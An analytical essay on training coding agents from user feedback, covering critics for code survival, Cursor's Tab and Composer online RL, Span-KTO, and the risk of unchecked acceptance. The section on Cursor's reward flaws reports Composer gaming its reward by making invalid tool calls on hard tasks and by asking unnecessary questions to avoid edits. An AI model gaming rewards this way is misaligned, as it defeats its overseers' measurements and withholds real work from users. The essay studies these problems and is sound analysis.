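The critic trained only on benchmark attempts was no better than chance at predicting which code users would keep or merge. It learned from only 4,238 attempts, which may partly explain the result. But SWE-RM and similar critics also learn from test results, so they too may fail to recognize work that users want.

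Wang and colleagues conclude that code survival is a better label than merging, based on AUCs of 0.69 and 0.58. The evidence is weaker than it appears. Each critic predicted its own kind of label, so the two figures come from different tests. When the critics did not learn the behaviours, the AUCs were almost equal (0.65 and 0.64). When the two critics that did learn them were used to choose attempts, their results differed by only two or three tasks out of 148.

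The researchers also suggest that survival helps because it captures partial success, but their best critic didn't use partial success. It treated a segment as successful only if every line survived, so the segment where 70 of 100 lines survived counted as a failure. A critic trained to predict the exact fraction had an AUC of 0.51, hardly better than guessing.

### Choosing attempts, stopping early and selecting training data

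The best critic's choices succeeded 15.9 points more often than random ones. Four of the eight attempts at each task came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. When the critic chose among only four attempts, its advantage over random choice was 3.9 points if all four came from Sonnet, 2.6 if all came from Opus, and 14.8 if they were drawn from both models. Much of its advantage therefore probably came from favouring the stronger model's work, which a developer could do without a critic.

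The behaviour labels made the critic more dependable. A critic trained on survival labels alone did 7.0 points better than chance with Sonnet's attempts but 8.1 points worse than chance with Opus's.

The critic can also save compute by accepting the first attempt that scores above 0.5. This rule took 1.35 attempts on average, 83% fewer than making all eight, and the paper reports a success rate 17.7 points above random selection. But the benchmark-only critic also gained 12.9 points with this rule, although it was worse than chance at choosing among finished attempts. The better critic therefore added only about 5 points. The difference in the number of attempts was clearer, since the benchmark-only critic needed 5.12.

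In the experiment most directly relevant to training, the researchers fine-tuned an agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, on three equal-sized selections of real segments and then tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training material | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original agent) | 233 (46.6%) |
| Segments chosen at random | 231 (46.2%) |
| Segments the critic scored highest | 239 (47.8%) |
| Segments whose code survived completely | 252 (50.4%) |

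Selecting segments with the critic improved the agent by six tasks, which could easily be chance. Selecting them by what users had kept improved it by 19. The difference may not be purely due to quality, because every segment in the group selected by what users kept produced code that somebody committed, while the other two groups could include segments in which the agent only answered a question. Still, the users' decisions were the more useful guide here, and using the critic to imitate them gave little of the benefit.

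OpenHands now uses the critic mainly to decide what a reviewer sees. As Wang and Smith (2026) explain in *The Verification Stack*, a low score can stop a run or make the agent try again before anyone looks at the result. Other automated reviewers then comment on the pull request, try out the changed software, and refer high-risk changes to a person. The critic's developers advise against using its score as the only measure of quality, partly because agents could learn to exploit it.

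### Training Composer on users' responses

Cursor had already trained a simpler product on its users' decisions. Its Tab model suggests edits as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts one by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

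0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

An agent's work is harder to reward, because one request can lead to many edits and the user has no single key for accepting them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

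1. Cursor puts the current version of Composer into service and collects billions of tokens of interactions with users.
2. Its software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs its usual tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

Speed matters because the rewards measure the behaviour of the version that users saw. If the model has changed a lot since then, training corrects behaviour that the model may no longer show. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions, which only a company with many users can collect in a few hours.

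Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the newly trained version and others the old one. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and responses were 10.3% faster. These are small improvements, and the post doesn't give the original rates, the number of users or margins of error.

The two measures of satisfaction are also close to what the training seems to reward. An agent that avoided difficult edits might well score better on both without becoming better at programming, and something like this happened during training.

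### Two flaws in Cursor's reward

Composer learned to exploit Cursor's reward in two ways. The first was to make invalid tool calls, such as a request to read a file in the wrong format. Cursor originally discarded examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer began making them on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures didn't count against it.

Training can encourage a response it never rewarded because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1. When training penalizes the ordinary responses to hard tasks, their probabilities fall and those of the remaining responses rise. Cursor fixed the flaw by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. Cursor's post doesn't explain how the company discovered the problem.

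The second flaw was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Some questions are useful, as when the user of `parse_duration` hasn't said whether "1h 30m" should work. But Cursor found that its reward never made editing the better choice again, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor was monitoring that share, so it noticed the decline and changed the reward.

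Cursor doesn't describe the fault in the formula, but an invented reward shows how this could happen. Suppose an edit earns 0 if the user keeps it and -1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. Even if the user would keep 95% of the edits, the expected reward for editing is -0.05, so asking is better whenever there is a chance of rejection. Tab's reward avoids this because an accepted suggestion earns more than silence.

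Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people trying to get their work done will object to a model that cheats, while a simulation just gives it a higher score. This is plausible for faults that get in a user's way, as both of Composer's did. But Cursor caught the excess of questions by tracking a metric its staff had chosen, which is also possible in a simulation. Users also have to notice a fault before they can object to it, so they would have no reason to complain about an agent that learned to write code with a hidden security hole.

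### Why Cursor doesn't rely on simulated users

Cursor still trains Composer mostly in simulated coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards there for coding style and communication, along with penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor's staff added further rewards when they saw new bad habits, for instance when the model started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments. (For Composer 2.5, Cursor also used the written hints described earlier.)

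The argument for also training on real sessions is that a computer is easier to simulate than its user. A container can reproduce a project's files and tools almost exactly, but a simulated user has to have a goal, leave part of it unstated and react to the result as a real person would. Real users can leave a lot unstated. In CursorBench, a test set that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the median request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, even though CursorBench tasks require much bigger changes.

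*TellOnce* (2026), a paper about agents that remember corrections, provides some evidence for this argument. It compares a simulated user with five real researchers on 790 judgements about whether to correct an agent. The simulator objected in 95.3% of the cases where the person would have, and wrongly objected in 6.0% of the others. But when a correction was due, its feedback expressed the person's preference only 66.8% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from only five people, but they suggest that it is easier to predict when a user will be unhappy than to say what the user wanted instead.

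### Approval and disapproval in users' replies

Real replies also need interpreting, usually by a language model. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company, and had a Qwen model label each reply as a positive, negative or neutral response to the assistant's previous work. "Start over" is negative, and so is pasting in an error message caused by the new code. "Do it", in response to a plan, is positive.

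Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. People who are content mostly move on to the next request. Praise is therefore too rare for a system to learn much from it alone, and treating every neutral reply as approval will sometimes reward work that nobody has looked at.

The Qwen Team trained a model on these conversations in several ways. The simplest was to have it imitate all of the assistant's work, regardless of how the user replied. Leaving out the work that users had disliked lowered the model's average score on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 37.2%. Even unsuccessful work evidently contains many steps worth learning.

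A method called Span-KTO did better. For each stretch of work S that received a positive or negative reply, it calculates

r(S) = ln(probability of S under the model being trained / probability of S under the original model)

Training raises r for work that users approved of and lowers it for work they disapproved of. The model imitates work that received neutral replies. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for imitating everything, and its score on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. Both models trained on the same conversations, so the improvement came from how the method used the replies, not from extra data. However, the team compared the best version from each training run, which may make all the scores a little too high.

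This is some of the clearest evidence that implicit feedback can improve an agent's weights. The engineers supplied the judgements while doing their jobs, and an automated critic turned their remarks into labels.

### Work that users accept without checking

These signals come from users, who have an advantage over paid raters because they know what they wanted and don't have to work it out from the request. But users aren't asked to look for faults, as the paid reviewers in the CriticGPT study were. If the duration function returns 5400 for "1h30m", a user may keep it without ever trying "5x".

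In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) show how misleading the resulting signal could be. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, users committed 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Yet code from the first group introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line, according to an automated scanner.

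The two kinds of session may involve different people and projects, so this doesn't prove that the users were careless. As Baumann and colleagues point out, the agent may also have been better at doing what users asked in the first kind of session. But a reward based only on how much code users keep would favour the sessions with more vulnerabilities.

Users can also approve an agent's requests out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A response to a plan is therefore probably a better sign of what the user thinks than an approved permission request. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work without step-by-step approval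 more often but also interrupt it more, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less attention. A training system that recorded only approvals would miss those interruptions.

Longer tasks will change user feedback again. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work in the background and hear from the user only every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be "crisper", because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

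A finished result is easier to judge as a whole, if the user examines it. But there is also more to examine, and one reply is then the only feedback on hundreds of actions, as a single test result is in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the user writes only "this isn't what I meant" after the agent has worked for four hours, someone or something still has to find the step where it went wrong.
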